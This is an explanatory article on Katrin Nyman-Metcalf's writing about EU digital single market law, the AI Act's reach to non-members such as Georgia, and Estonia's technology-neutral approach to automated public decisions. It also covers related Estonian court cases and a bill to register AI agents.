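# Katrin Nyman-Metcalf on how the EU regulates AI and digital markets

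## Who is Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, and which EU rules are at issue?

Katrin Nyman-Metcalf is a law scholar in Estonia who studies how law adapts to new technology, especially communications technology. She is Adjunct Professor of Communications Law at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and has worked for many years with the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that helps governments move their services online. Her writing on the European Union deals with the digital single market, which is the EU's effort to remove national barriers to online trade, services and data, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Her surname is printed both with and without the hyphen.

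### Career

Nyman-Metcalf worked on space law before moving into technology law. She took a master's degree at Uppsala University in Sweden in 1986 and a doctorate there, on space law, in 1999, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf (Dr)*. The same profile lists her research interests as IT and communications law, outer space, international decision-making, human rights and the rule of law. She has stayed involved in the space field, and Salzburg Global's *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf* lists her as chair of the European Space Agency's International Relations Committee.

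She was previously a full professor and head of the chair of law and technology at TalTech, according to *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf*, her speaker page for a human rights conference in Estonia. Alongside her teaching, she has worked as a consultant in more than 40 countries, according to the same page. Much of this work is reading draft or existing media and communications laws for bodies such as the European Commission and the OSCE, the European security organisation. She also helps set up regulators and trains officials, especially in countries coming out of conflict.

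The e-Governance Academy does similar work on a larger scale. According to its *Meet the team*, its staff have helped Ukraine connect its state databases, worked on civil registration in Tonga and drawn up an interoperability framework for Benin. They also train officials and keep an index of national cybersecurity. In 2018 Nyman-Metcalf directed the academy's programme on research and legal aspects, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf* (2018). By 2024 the academy called her an associated expert, and in 2026 a partner.

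In a 2019 article on Estonian e-governance, Nyman Metcalf suggested that the country's example could inspire others, and the academy promotes that example abroad. She has also helped make Estonian policy. In *Autonoomsete intelligentsete tehnoloogiate kasutamisega seotud õiguslikud küsimused*, a conference paper on the legal questions that autonomous technologies raise, Kerikmäe and Tehver (2019) name her in the TalTech group that studied the law of "kratts", the Estonian word for a helpful but untrustworthy folklore creature, now also used for AI. So when she explains why Estonia did something, she is often explaining a choice that she or her close colleagues advised on. She knows the reasons well, but perhaps has less distance from them than an outside critic would.

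### The works

Seven pieces of writing or speech supply most of the evidence on her views:

- A journal article of December 2018, written with Ioannis Papageorgiou, a political scientist at Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. Nyman-Metcalf and Papageorgiou (2018), in *The European Union Digital Single Market*, looked at what EU digital rules mean for neighbouring states, Georgia in particular.
- A column of 7 May 2019 on the website of ERR, the Estonian public broadcaster, by Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe (2019), *Krattide õiguskuulekusest*. The title means roughly "On whether kratts obey the law". Tanel Kerikmäe is a law professor at TalTech.
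- A journal article of 2021, again with Kerikmäe, in a special issue of the Singapore Academy of Law Journal. Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe (2021), in *Machines are taking over*, took up liability, legal procedure and human rights, with cases from Estonia.
- An interview of March 2024 on the AI Act, which the journalist Plantera (2024) published as *Can EU regulation ensure a conscious use of AI?*, a podcast with a written version.
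- A country report of 2026 on automated decisions in Estonian public administration. Nyman-Metcalf (2026), in *Estonia*, answered a set of questions for the Italian Journal of Public Law.
- An essay of 2026 for the e-Governance Academy, in which Nyman Metcalf (2026), in *AI in society*, asked how far the law can keep AI under human control.
- An undated blog post for the Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human rights institute on whose board she sits: Nyman Metcalf, *Should Machines Be Allowed To Do Everything They Can?*

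The last three are hers alone, so they are the safest guide to what she thinks. The co-authored works don't show who wrote which passage. The interview needs more care because the written version mixes her quoted answers with Plantera's commentary, and some of the more general praise of the AI Act is Plantera's.

She has also written on related subjects. *Human rights perspectives on law and technology* (Nyman Metcalf, 2020) is about Estonian e-governance, and a 2022 article with Papageorgiou, listed in a TalTech list of publications, is about digital market rules in Asia.

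### The digital single market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented its digital single market strategy in May 2015. Goods had moved fairly freely between member states for two decades by then, but national borders still often restricted online trade. A web shop in one country could turn away a customer from another, and a film subscription bought at home might stop working abroad. The strategy had three broad aims: to give people and firms better access to online goods and services across borders, to improve the conditions for networks and digital services, and to increase economic growth from the digital economy.

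Two years later, the Commission judged the programme to be on track. Dittrich (2017), in *Balancing Ambition and Pragmatism for the Digital Single Market*, reports that the Commission promised further proposals on the data economy, online platforms and cybersecurity in its May 2017 midterm review, with hopes of completion by 2019. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was not formally part of the strategy but was supposed to act as an "overarching dome" for it, since firms can move data across borders more easily when one set of privacy rules covers the whole Union.

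ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, welcomed the aims but thought the measures too weak to make national rules uniform. In *The Next Steps for the Digital Single Market*, it argued that the main task left for the next Commission was to remove the regulatory barriers that split the European market.

How far an EU measure can do that depends partly on its legal form. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union distinguishes a regulation from a directive:

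- A regulation applies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law, and a company in Tallinn and a company in Lisbon face the same text.
- A directive binds each member state to a result but leaves it to choose the form and methods. Each parliament then passes its own law, and the versions can differ.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive produced a different statute in each member country. The GDPR, which is a regulation, replaced it in 2018. Neither a directive nor a regulation by itself binds a country outside the Union, and Nyman-Metcalf and Papageorgiou's question about Georgia starts from this limit.

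The AI Act is also a regulation, so it is directly applicable, but member states still have work to do. Nyman-Metcalf describes Estonia as still choosing the responsible authorities and legislating on sanctions, which she expected to be finished by the third quarter of 2025. The report is dated 2026, so this passage must have been written before the issue came out, and it does not show where Estonia stands now.

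### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed in July 2026 and changed several of the Act's dates.

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, as does the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*.

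| Level of risk | Example | Resulting duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character | A ban | February 2025 |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Strict duties before and after sale | December 2027 |
| Limited | A chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | August 2026 |
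| Minimal | A spam filter | None under the Act | – |

The ban now covers nine practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including the one on scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The amending regulation added the ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places in a few limited situations.

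Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as the CV sorter. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the risks and use data good enough to minimize discriminatory results. The provider must also keep logs that make results traceable, document the system for the authorities, and give clear information to the deployer, here the employer who uses the software. The system must be accurate and secure and allow human oversight. Once it is in use, the employer must provide that oversight, the provider must keep monitoring the system, and both must report serious incidents.

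None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses in listed sensitive areas, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The amending regulation postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first of them until October 2026.

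The high-risk list also includes some uses of AI to decide who gets essential public services. That matters for Estonia, where public authorities already issue many decisions by computer. Whether the Act covers a particular system still depends on what the system does and whether it counts as AI.

The European Commission prefers to call the limited level "transparency risk", which describes its duties better. Besides the rule for chatbots, this level requires providers of generative AI to make its output identifiable and deployers to label deepfakes. The great majority of AI systems in use in the EU are at the minimal level.

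The AI Act assigns risk levels to uses, so one technique can fall under more than one level. The clearest example is emotion recognition, which the Act bans in workplaces and schools and treats as high-risk elsewhere. This bears on an old argument about whether law should regulate a tool or the activity people use it for. The Act is named after a technology but classifies it mostly by activity.

General-purpose models do not fit that scheme, which classifies AI by use, because their uses are still open. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them; the Council and the Parliament added one, which regulates the models by their capabilities. All providers have transparency and copyright duties, including publishing a summary of their training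 data. Providers of the most capable or most widely used models, which may carry what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. These rules have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet them.

The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and fine companies. National authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems, although the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more control over systems built on general-purpose models. A board of member states' representatives advises on how to apply the rules consistently, and a panel of independent scientists helps with enforcement.

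### Estonia as a digital state

Russo, Mollins and Rispal, writing for the OECD, call Estonia a widely recognised pioneer of digital government, and two pieces of infrastructure explain much of that reputation. The first is the digital ID. Nyman-Metcalf writes that all residents have one and use it, along with its digital signature, to deal with companies as well as the state. The second is X-Road, the system through which public databases exchange data. Estonian law forbids the state to keep the same information in two databases, so offices read it from the register that holds it instead of asking the citizen again. Access goes to named individuals rather than whole institutions. The body that holds a database and the body that wants to use it agree by contract who may see what, and every access is recorded. Most of the traffic, however, consists of automatic updates between databases. X-Road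 is older than the present wave of AI, but it makes automation easy because the data are already digital and connected. Around 60 public authorities have carried out projects with an AI component. Nyman-Metcalf adds that the older systems can also hold back the newest ones, because they work well and people are used to them.

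## What does the EU's digital single market mean for countries outside the EU?

A Georgian company that sells software in Estonia may have to follow an EU regulation even though the regulation does not bind the Georgian state. Georgia has also agreed to bring many of its own laws into line with EU law, although it has no vote on EU rules.

### The 2018 argument

Nyman-Metcalf and Papageorgiou argue that because digitalisation "implies a borderless world", the digital market needs a different form of governance from the rest of the single market. They add that the digital market raises practical and political issues for non-EU countries that trade closely with the EU. They take the point of view of states in the European Neighbourhood Policy, particularly Georgia. The policy is the EU's framework for relations with nearby non-members to its east and south.

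To use my own example, when a Georgian winery exports wine to Germany, customs officials can check the papers and turn the shipment back. But when a Georgian company sells software to a German customer, the customer logs in, so no shipment passes through customs and no official sees the sale. To apply its rules to such sales, the EU has to tie them to something other than a border crossing, such as the customer's location.

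In October 2017, before the article appeared, ministers from the EU and the six countries of its Eastern Partnership (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine) met in Tallinn and endorsed closer digital cooperation, according to the European Commission's *EU neighbours*. The article's journal issue also included an editorial by Chochia and Kerikmäe (2018), *Digital Single Market as an Element in EU-Georgian Cooperation*.

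### Is the digital world borderless?

Taken literally, the premise is false, and already was in 2018. Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country since 2015, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017. The EU has charged VAT on digital services from foreign sellers since 2003.

Borders also persist online within the EU. Marcus (2024), writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, judged that the measures on geo-blocking, VAT and parcel delivery were incomplete or had not yet met their aims. Sitra (2026), a Finnish public innovation fund, describes "a form of internal trade conflict" among the member states.

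There is some evidence that legal borders affect how much countries trade online. The European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision", a finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, which lets companies send data there without extra safeguards. Ferracane and co-authors (2023) found that countries with such decisions trade more digitally with each other, and that about 7% of digital value-added trade shifted towards this group. The effect seems to depend a lot on the adequacy granted to US companies, so a small country should not expect the same gain. Georgia has no adequacy decision, while Israel, which the Neighbourhood Policy also covers, has had one since 2011.

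The premise holds up better as a claim about technology, because a service can reach a foreign customer without anything passing a border checkpoint. That is enough to support the conclusion about governance. But Georgia's problem depends on legal borders, since without them it would not matter whether a company was inside or outside the EU.

### Two ways EU rules reach a non-member

One way EU rules reach countries outside the EU is through legal approximation, in which a country rewrites its own law to match the EU's. The EU and Georgia signed an Association Agreement in 2014, and it came fully into force in July 2016. Its annexes list EU laws, many with a deadline. For each one, Georgia has to pass its own law with matching content, which Georgian authorities and courts then apply. That law binds firms in Georgia whether or not they have customers in the EU.

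The EU keeps changing its laws, which creates a difficulty for Georgia. The EU replaced its main telecoms directives with a single code in 2018, four years after Georgia signed. A joint council can update the annexes only if both sides agree, so Georgia can refuse to add a law to them but cannot amend the law itself.

CEPS's *Digital and Cyber Dimensions of the EU Association Agreements* (2021) recommended updating the agreements with Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine on electronic communications and audiovisual policy. In *Expanding the EU Digital Agenda to Georgia*, Jangiani (2023) found that the EU's digital agenda was still missing from the framework for its eastern partners. Jangiani proposed extending two newer laws to Georgia: the Digital Services Act, on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act, on the power of the largest platforms. Copying such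 laws may be of limited use to a country of under four million people, since a global platform has much less to lose there than in the EU.

The other way is for an EU law to bind foreign firms directly. Two provisions matter most here:

- **GDPR, Article 3.** The regulation applies to a firm with no office in the EU if it handles personal data in order to offer goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitor their behaviour there.
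- **AI Act, Article 2.** The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it.

The AI Act came after the 2018 article, but the European Parliament counts it among the key laws of the digital single market in *The ubiquitous digital single market*. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung writes in a policy paper on the EU's digital trade with its neighbours that complex data rules such as the GDPR have raised trade barriers for these countries.

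EU rules reach foreign firms much faster when they apply directly than when a country aligns its own law with them. The GDPR has applied to Georgian firms with customers in the EU since it took effect in May 2018. Georgia's own data protection law modelled on the GDPR did not take effect until March 2024.

### An example: recruitment software from Tbilisi

Suppose a company in Tbilisi sells an employer in Tallinn an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and keeps the applicants' data on its own servers in Georgia. This hypothetical case does not come from Nyman-Metcalf and Papageorgiou.

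| Law | Why it matters to the company | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | The company puts a high-risk system on the EU market | Meet the provider's duties from December 2027 and appoint a representative in the EU |
| GDPR, through a contract | The employer answers for the applicants' data and may use only suppliers that protect it | Accept the employer's data protection terms, usually including the EU's standard clauses for sending data abroad |
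| GDPR, directly | This applies only if the company itself offers services to people in the EU, for example through a job portal, or monitors them | Comply with the regulation in its own right |
| Georgian data protection law | The company is based in Georgia | Follow rules similar to the GDPR, under a Georgian regulator |

The AI Act lets providers of recruitment software check their own compliance, so the company would not need an outside inspector, though it would still have to produce the documents, logs and risk assessments. An Estonian authority might struggle to collect a fine in Tbilisi, but it could order the tool off the market, and the company would then lose its customers in the EU.

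Georgia had almost no say in these rules. It has no commissioner, no members of the European Parliament and no minister in the Council, so it had no vote on the AI Act. Its government or the company could have commented through the Commission's public consultations, which are open to anyone. A rival firm in Tallinn would have the same main duties under the Act, but Estonia had a vote in the Council and seven members of the Parliament.

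If Georgia passed its own copy of the AI Act, the company would still have to comply with the EU's version, because the EU does not automatically accept compliance with a similar foreign law. The Georgian law might help the company prepare, though, and it would protect job applicants in Georgia.

### Ukraine and Moldova move closer

Seven years after the article, Ivasechko, Tsebenko and two colleagues at Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine examined the Eastern Partnership countries' progress towards joining the EU's digital market, in *The Integration of the Eastern Partnership Countries' Digital Markets* (2025). In their view, the countries want to join that market mainly because they want to join the EU itself. Much of the practical work has been done through EU4Digital, an EU programme that began in 2016. For instance, it has produced a model law on electronic communications and run a pilot on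 digital signatures with Armenia, Georgia and Ukraine.

They think the EU and all six countries are unlikely to form a single digital market. In the medium term, they expect Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine to move towards EU rules and the other three to fall short. This fits the 2018 claim that the digital market raises political issues as well as practical ones. On the practical side, parcels take several days longer than in the EU, and online sales made up only 1.1% of Georgian retail in a 2018 estimate, against a European average of 12%.

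Their evidence on the countries' progress is weaker because it consists largely of general digital rankings. In the UN's 2022 e-government ranking, Belarus came 58th and Georgia 60th. In the 2023 Network Readiness Index, which compares how well countries use digital technology, Azerbaijan came 75th and Georgia 78th. Neither Belarus nor Azerbaijan has an association agreement like Georgia's. A government can put its services online without adopting EU law, so these rankings are weak evidence of how closely a country's laws match the EU's.

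Ivasechko and colleagues also credit the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread abroad through the pull of the EU's market. They apply it to candidate countries that change their laws in order to join. Bradford uses the term more narrowly, for companies that follow EU rules elsewhere because it is cheaper than running two versions of a product. The Tbilisi company might do that, but when the Georgian parliament copies a directive, it is fulfilling a treaty commitment.

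Mobile roaming is a better test because it shows non-members entering part of the digital market. On 1 January 2026, Ukraine and Moldova joined the EU's "roam like at home" area, where travellers pay domestic prices for calls, texts and data. They are the first countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to join, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine and Moldova Join EU's 'Roam Like at Home' Zone*.

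MLex's *Moldova and Ukraine join EU's mobile roaming area* (2026) reports that Moldova and Ukraine had to bring their laws into line with the EU's roaming rules before joining. Ukraine did this through a national law that the government promoted as "digital visa-free travel", according to UNN's *Ukrainians in the EU can now use mobile communications and the internet* (2026). Roaming had already become cheaper before the two countries were full members of the area. Ukrainian and EU operators made a voluntary deal in 2022, and charges for Moldovans fell under a 2024 agreement, according to EU4Moldova's *EU mobile roaming benefits extended to Moldova and Ukraine as of 2026*. In 2026, the lower prices became a legal right.

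A country that aligns its laws with the EU's can gain access to the digital single market before it becomes a member, at least in one narrow field. Roaming also shows that technology that works across borders does little by itself to create a single market. Phones from Kyiv worked in Warsaw long before 2026, but the price of using them still depended on whether the user had crossed a border.

On 13 October 2026 the EU opened accession talks with Ukraine on two groups of negotiating chapters, one on the internal market and one on competitiveness and inclusive growth, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). The second group includes the chapter on digital transformation and media. Moldova took the same step that day, and both countries now have 24 of 33 chapters open, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026).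 A candidate has to adopt EU digital law much more fully than an associated country does, but it also gets a vote on later laws if it joins.

### Georgia moves away

Georgia, the article's main case, has gone in the opposite direction. It became an EU candidate in December 2023. In June 2024 the EU in effect halted Georgia's accession after the country passed a law on "transparency of foreign influence", as Abramovych (2026) reported for Radio Svoboda. Georgia's authorities then decided not to pursue accession talks until 2028, according to Batumelebi's *Georgia Called 'Candidate Country in Name Only' in EU Annual Enlargement Package* (2025).

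Relations have worsened since. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 436 to 145 for a resolution accusing the ruling party, Georgian Dream, of reversing the country's European integration, according to the Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Georgia* (2026). On 4 November the Commission again called Georgia a candidate "in name only", and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said accession "remains de facto halted". The Commission also warned that Georgians could lose more of their visa-free travel, according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). The Commission will give Georgia no new recommendations on accession negotiations, according to JAMnews' *European Commission* (2026). EU foreign ministers plan to discuss the country again in January 2027.

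This contradicts part of the forecast by Ivasechko and colleagues, who put Georgia in the leading group while noting in the same article that its path to membership had stopped. It also makes the problem from 2018 harder. Halting accession does not by itself end the Association Agreement, so Georgia is still committed to approximating its laws to the EU's. The Tbilisi company will have the same duties under the AI Act in December 2027 as it would have had with the talks under way. But Georgia's only realistic route to a vote on the next such law is closed for now.

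## Why did Estonia decide against an AI law of its own?

Estonia has no AI law of its own, partly because, unlike Georgia, it had a vote on the AI Act. In 2019 legal experts advised the government to amend existing laws instead of writing a single new one. Ministries kept considering national rules for two more years, but the government dropped the idea in 2021, when the European Commission announced a regulation for the whole EU.

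### Technology-neutral law

Estonia has no statute on AI and no legal definition of an automated administrative decision, one that a computer system issues without direct human intervention. An authority may automate its decisions if the law for its own field allows it. Nyman-Metcalf describes this approach as deliberate. Since the state began to move its services online around 2000, legislators have usually treated technology as a tool and written it into general laws.

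The Commercial Pledges Act is one such law. A company that borrows against its movable property has to enter the pledge in a public register. If it sends a digitally signed application through the register's online system, the system records the application automatically. The Act does not mention AI or any other type of software, so the state could replace the register's software without asking parliament to amend the Act. Similar provisions on land, ships and taxes do not mention software either.

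Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a well-known case for this approach in 1996, arguing that lawyers should study the separate issues the internet raised rather than invent a "law of cyberspace". Seng (2021), in his *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe's article, thinks Easterbrook was right in many respects. But he also mentions data protection law, which legislators wrote in response to a particular technology, the automated processing of personal data. That exception matters in Estonia because the GDPR has special rules for decisions made without human involvement.

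### The 2019 study

In March 2018 the Government Office and the economics ministry set up an expert group to prepare for AI (the Ministry of Justice dates the group to August). The Government Office then commissioned a legal analysis, which TalTech and the law firm Tehver & Partners carried out between December 2018 and April 2019. They interviewed companies building or using kratts and compared the rules of countries with similar legal systems. Nyman-Metcalf belonged to the research group, but she cites the study as the work of Kerikmäe and others.

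The researchers advised against a single, comprehensive AI law. Nyman-Metcalf explains that AI raised too many unrelated issues for one law, and that much of the technology was still too immature for useful regulation. For example, a single law might have to cover both who pays when a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and what a tax office has to explain when it refuses a refund by computer. It would then have to repeat large parts of the law of damages and of administrative law.

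Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019) summarised the study with a different emphasis in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"). In their account, a kratt expresses a person's will because it carries out a task that the person has set, even if the person has left it a lot of freedom. The law can therefore continue to address people. They set aside the "superkratt", a machine with a will of its own, because they did not expect one in the near future.

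Some of these reasons hold up better today than others. AI still raises largely unrelated legal issues, but the immaturity of the technology was only a reason to wait. The argument that a kratt is a tool works best when someone can trace its actions to an instruction, which is harder with software that carries out long tasks by itself.

The advice did not amount to leaving the law alone. Kerikmäe and colleagues list a number of gaps in existing laws, with proposals for most of them:

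| Field | Problem in 2019 | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State liability | The law was not clear enough about kratts that authorities use | Treat the kratt's actions as the authority's own, even if the developer made the error |
| Private law | Developers, producers and users did not know how they would share the risk | Consider a general rule that a kratt's actions count as those of its user |
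| Criminal law | Only a human could count as the instrument through which someone else commits a crime | Consider extending the concept to kratts |
| Administrative procedure | The rules assumed that a human acts, for example by signing a document | Drop such requirements where people's rights do not depend on them |
| Product liability | Consumers might be unable to prove what went wrong inside a complex product | Review the burden of proof, but wait for the Commission's plans |

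They saw no need for new legal grounds for using personal data, because the GDPR's grounds apply whether or not AI does the processing.

Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe brought the subject to a wider public in a 2019 column on whether kratts obey the law. According to the study, that question is a figure of speech, because the duty to obey falls on whoever uses the kratt.

According to TalTech's summary, they asked in their 2021 article whether the use of AI is always appropriate, and thought that some laws apply to it fairly easily while others "may require innovative thinking". This is more cautious than saying that existing law is good enough. Commenting on the article, Kerikmäe warned against hasty decisions on regulation that leave out important interest groups. Nyman-Metcalf's 2026 report cites the article for the narrower point that Estonian provisions on automatic registration do not mention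 AI.

### From a national plan to an EU regulation

The government's action plan for 2019 to 2021 instructed the Ministry of Justice to draft whatever legal changes AI required. The ministry considered rules for "algorithmic systems" in a statement of legislative intent from August 2020, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (Ministry of Justice, 2020). The term covers both programs that learn and programs that follow fixed rules, because the ministry thought that either could seriously affect people's rights. Its examples included a faulty Swedish system that stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people and turned out to have an error rate of 10 to 15%, and a school operator in Houston that used an algorithm to end teachers' contracts and could not explain it in court.

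When the Commission announced its plans in 2021, the government dropped the idea of a general Estonian law and worked on the EU legislation instead. Nyman-Metcalf does not explain why, but there were strong practical reasons. An EU regulation would override any conflicting Estonian rules, so companies might have had to adapt to Estonian rules and then to EU ones within a few years. In the Council, Estonia could also influence rules for a much larger market than its own.

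### Unemployment benefit by computer

The unemployment insurance fund is an example of the Estonian approach. In 2019 parliament amended the Unemployment Insurance Act to let the fund issue decisions without direct human intervention if the circumstances and content of the decision allowed it.

The fund needed this explicit authorisation because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is for decisions that national law permits, as long as that law also contains suitable safeguards. So although Estonia's law does not favour any particular software, it has to specify whether the fund can make decisions without an official.

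The fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. Nyman-Metcalf does not explain the gap, but there is a good reason to start with grants, because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without an income. Every automated decision comes with information on how to contest it, but this only helps people who notice that something is wrong. If a former employer has recorded too short a period of work, for example, no official will look at the error until the claimant spots it.

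Nyman-Metcalf counts about 170 uses of AI in around 60 public authorities. The count includes tools that make no decisions, such as chatbots, and leaves out the many automated decisions that don't involve AI. The tax authority, for example, can register a firm for VAT or repay excess tax by applying fixed rules.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Private companies build most of these systems in cooperation with the authorities, but an authority can't excuse a wrong result by blaming its supplier. The Tallinn Administrative Court made this clear in July 2023, in a case about the placement of pupils in schools (3-23-1142). The court pointed out that someone orders an IT system and sets its parameters. If the task description rests on wrong facts or breaches the law, the result will also be wrong, and the authority has to correct it.

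Suppose a city must offer each child a place at a nearby school, but its software measures distance in a straight line across a river with no bridge. The software has followed the city's instructions, and the city is responsible for the result. Kerikmäe and colleagues had proposed writing much the same principle into the law on state liability.

The same court had decided a forestry case (3-22-369) in December 2022. The claimants argued that the constitution gave no clear basis for using AI and that AI could not make discretionary decisions, which require an official to weigh the circumstances. The defence replied that no AI had been involved, only semi-automatic data processing, and that officials had set the criteria and controlled the results. It also argued that automation is a means of exercising state power, not a separate authority. The court found that the claimants' rights could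 be protected because unclear cases could move from a simplified procedure to a full one, which includes human intervention.

Both cases suggest that responsibility lies with the authority, but both are first-instance judgments about systems whose criteria people had set. The forestry case leaves open whether a system that learns may exercise discretion. The meaning of "AI" is also unsettled in Estonian law. In another case that month, the court used a 2009 dictionary to explain the term.

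### Do learning systems fit general law?

The most serious legal criticism of the Estonian approach comes from *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020), which discusses what happens when the state uses machine learning. Ivo Pilving chairs the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber and Monika Mikiver was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, but they were giving their personal views.

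Pilving and Mikiver distinguish programs in which a person has defined every step from programs that adjust their own parameters to fit past data. A lawyer can compare the first kind with the statute rule by rule, but even the developer may be unable to explain a particular result from the second. Statutes also contain deliberately vague terms, such as "overriding public interest", which officials have to apply to situations that the legislator did not foresee. Pilving and Mikiver doubt that patterns in old decisions are enough to apply such terms, and they do not think that periodic testing would catch every departure from the law.

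Pilving and Mikiver also raise a constitutional problem. Under section 3 of Estonia's constitution, the state may exercise power only on the basis of law. They see no need for a special provision if machine learning only helps to prepare a decision, for example by forecasting emissions before an official rules on an environmental permit. If the official merely signs off on the system's output or is no longer involved, parliament may have to approve the arrangement. They think a blanket power to automate any decision could be unconstitutional, and they cite for comparison a clause that the 2019 study had proposed for the Administrative Procedure Act.

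In the article, Pilving and Mikiver called it "naïve and dangerous" to believe that a kratt would soon take part in reasoned debate or comprehend legal texts. Language models now argue fluently about legal texts, whether or not they comprehend them. This weakens the claim that software cannot deal with vague terms. It does less to solve the problem of explanation, since a model can produce a plausible justification that does not describe how it reached its answer.

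Nyman-Metcalf's report contains a reply to the general objection, though she does not address Pilving and Mikiver directly. If automation is just another way of doing administrative tasks, every safeguard in administrative, data protection and cybersecurity law applies to it. People can log in to a state website and see which authorities have accessed their data, including by automatic query, and the authorities have to explain why. She also reads the court cases as showing that a human may have to step in if an automated process cannot protect the values at stake.

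Pilving and Mikiver agree that the decision formally belongs to the authority, which remains responsible for it, but they worry that the authority may not control the decision. General law offers a remedy, because Estonian authorities normally have to give reasons for their written decisions, and a court can annul a decision that lacks them. But somebody has to bring the case, and by then the system may have decided thousands of other cases in the same way.

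The debate has since turned to a bill that would let every authority automate any decision it has the power to make, with AI if it wishes. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs was collecting opinions on the bill at the end of 2025 and described it as technology-neutral. An earlier, similar bill lapsed at the end of a parliamentary term.

The University of Tartu's law faculty, in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), objected that decisions made by officials and by programs differ in substance. An official weighs the facts of a case and can explain why some mattered more than others, whereas a program sorts the case into a category. The faculty cites SyRI as a warning. This Dutch system combined data from several agencies to flag possible benefit fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to private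 life, partly because people could not find out which risk indicators it used.

The ministry answered that software can exercise discretion if people have standardised the considerations beforehand, and that anyone affected can ask for a human to check the result. Its example was deciding whether to charge interest on a late payment, based on the length of the delay and the person's record. The answer is convincing for that decision but much less so for withdrawing a business's licence, yet the draft made no distinction between the two. The unemployment insurance amendment handles this better, because parliament considered one kind of decision and authorised its automation. A law can specify what an authority may use a tool for without specifying which tool.

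### What the AI Act adds

General administrative law mostly addresses bad automated decisions after an authority has made them. The AI Act adds duties that apply beforehand, such as the risk management and human oversight that high-risk systems will need. Public bodies will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most of these systems. An Estonian law permitting automation cannot remove these duties, but the Tartu faculty feared that a general power to automate would lead officials to overlook them.

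Whether the AI Act covers the unemployment insurance fund's decisions depends on the kind of software the fund uses. If the fund began to judge claims with a system that learns from past cases, it would probably have to meet the high-risk requirements, because the system would decide who gets an essential benefit. If it only applies rules that people have written, its software probably does not count as AI under the Act, and a claimant has to rely on the GDPR and general Estonian law. The ministry's 2020 plan for "algorithmic systems" covered both types, so in this respect it was broader than the EU law that replaced it.

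The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisory authorities and set penalties. It is unclear whether Estonia has done either. Setting penalties requires some legal work because, according to the GDPR, Estonia's legal system does not provide for the usual EU administrative fines. Its data protection authority instead imposes fines through misdemeanour proceedings. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act.

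### A code for AI agents

Estonia is now preparing rules for one kind of AI, agents that carry out tasks such as buying a plane ticket on a person's behalf. The cabinet approved a bill on them on 12 November 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), people could register a code for an agent, and authorities could look up whom it acts for. At first, each person could register only one agent, and companies could not register any. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, argued that agents need state regulation because people entrust them with information such as credit card details. Experts warned that the register could create security risks and might not achieve its aims.

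The consultation lasted 12 days, according to Delovye Vedomosti, a Russian-language business paper in Estonia, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the bill. Kerikmäe had warned against similar haste in 2021.

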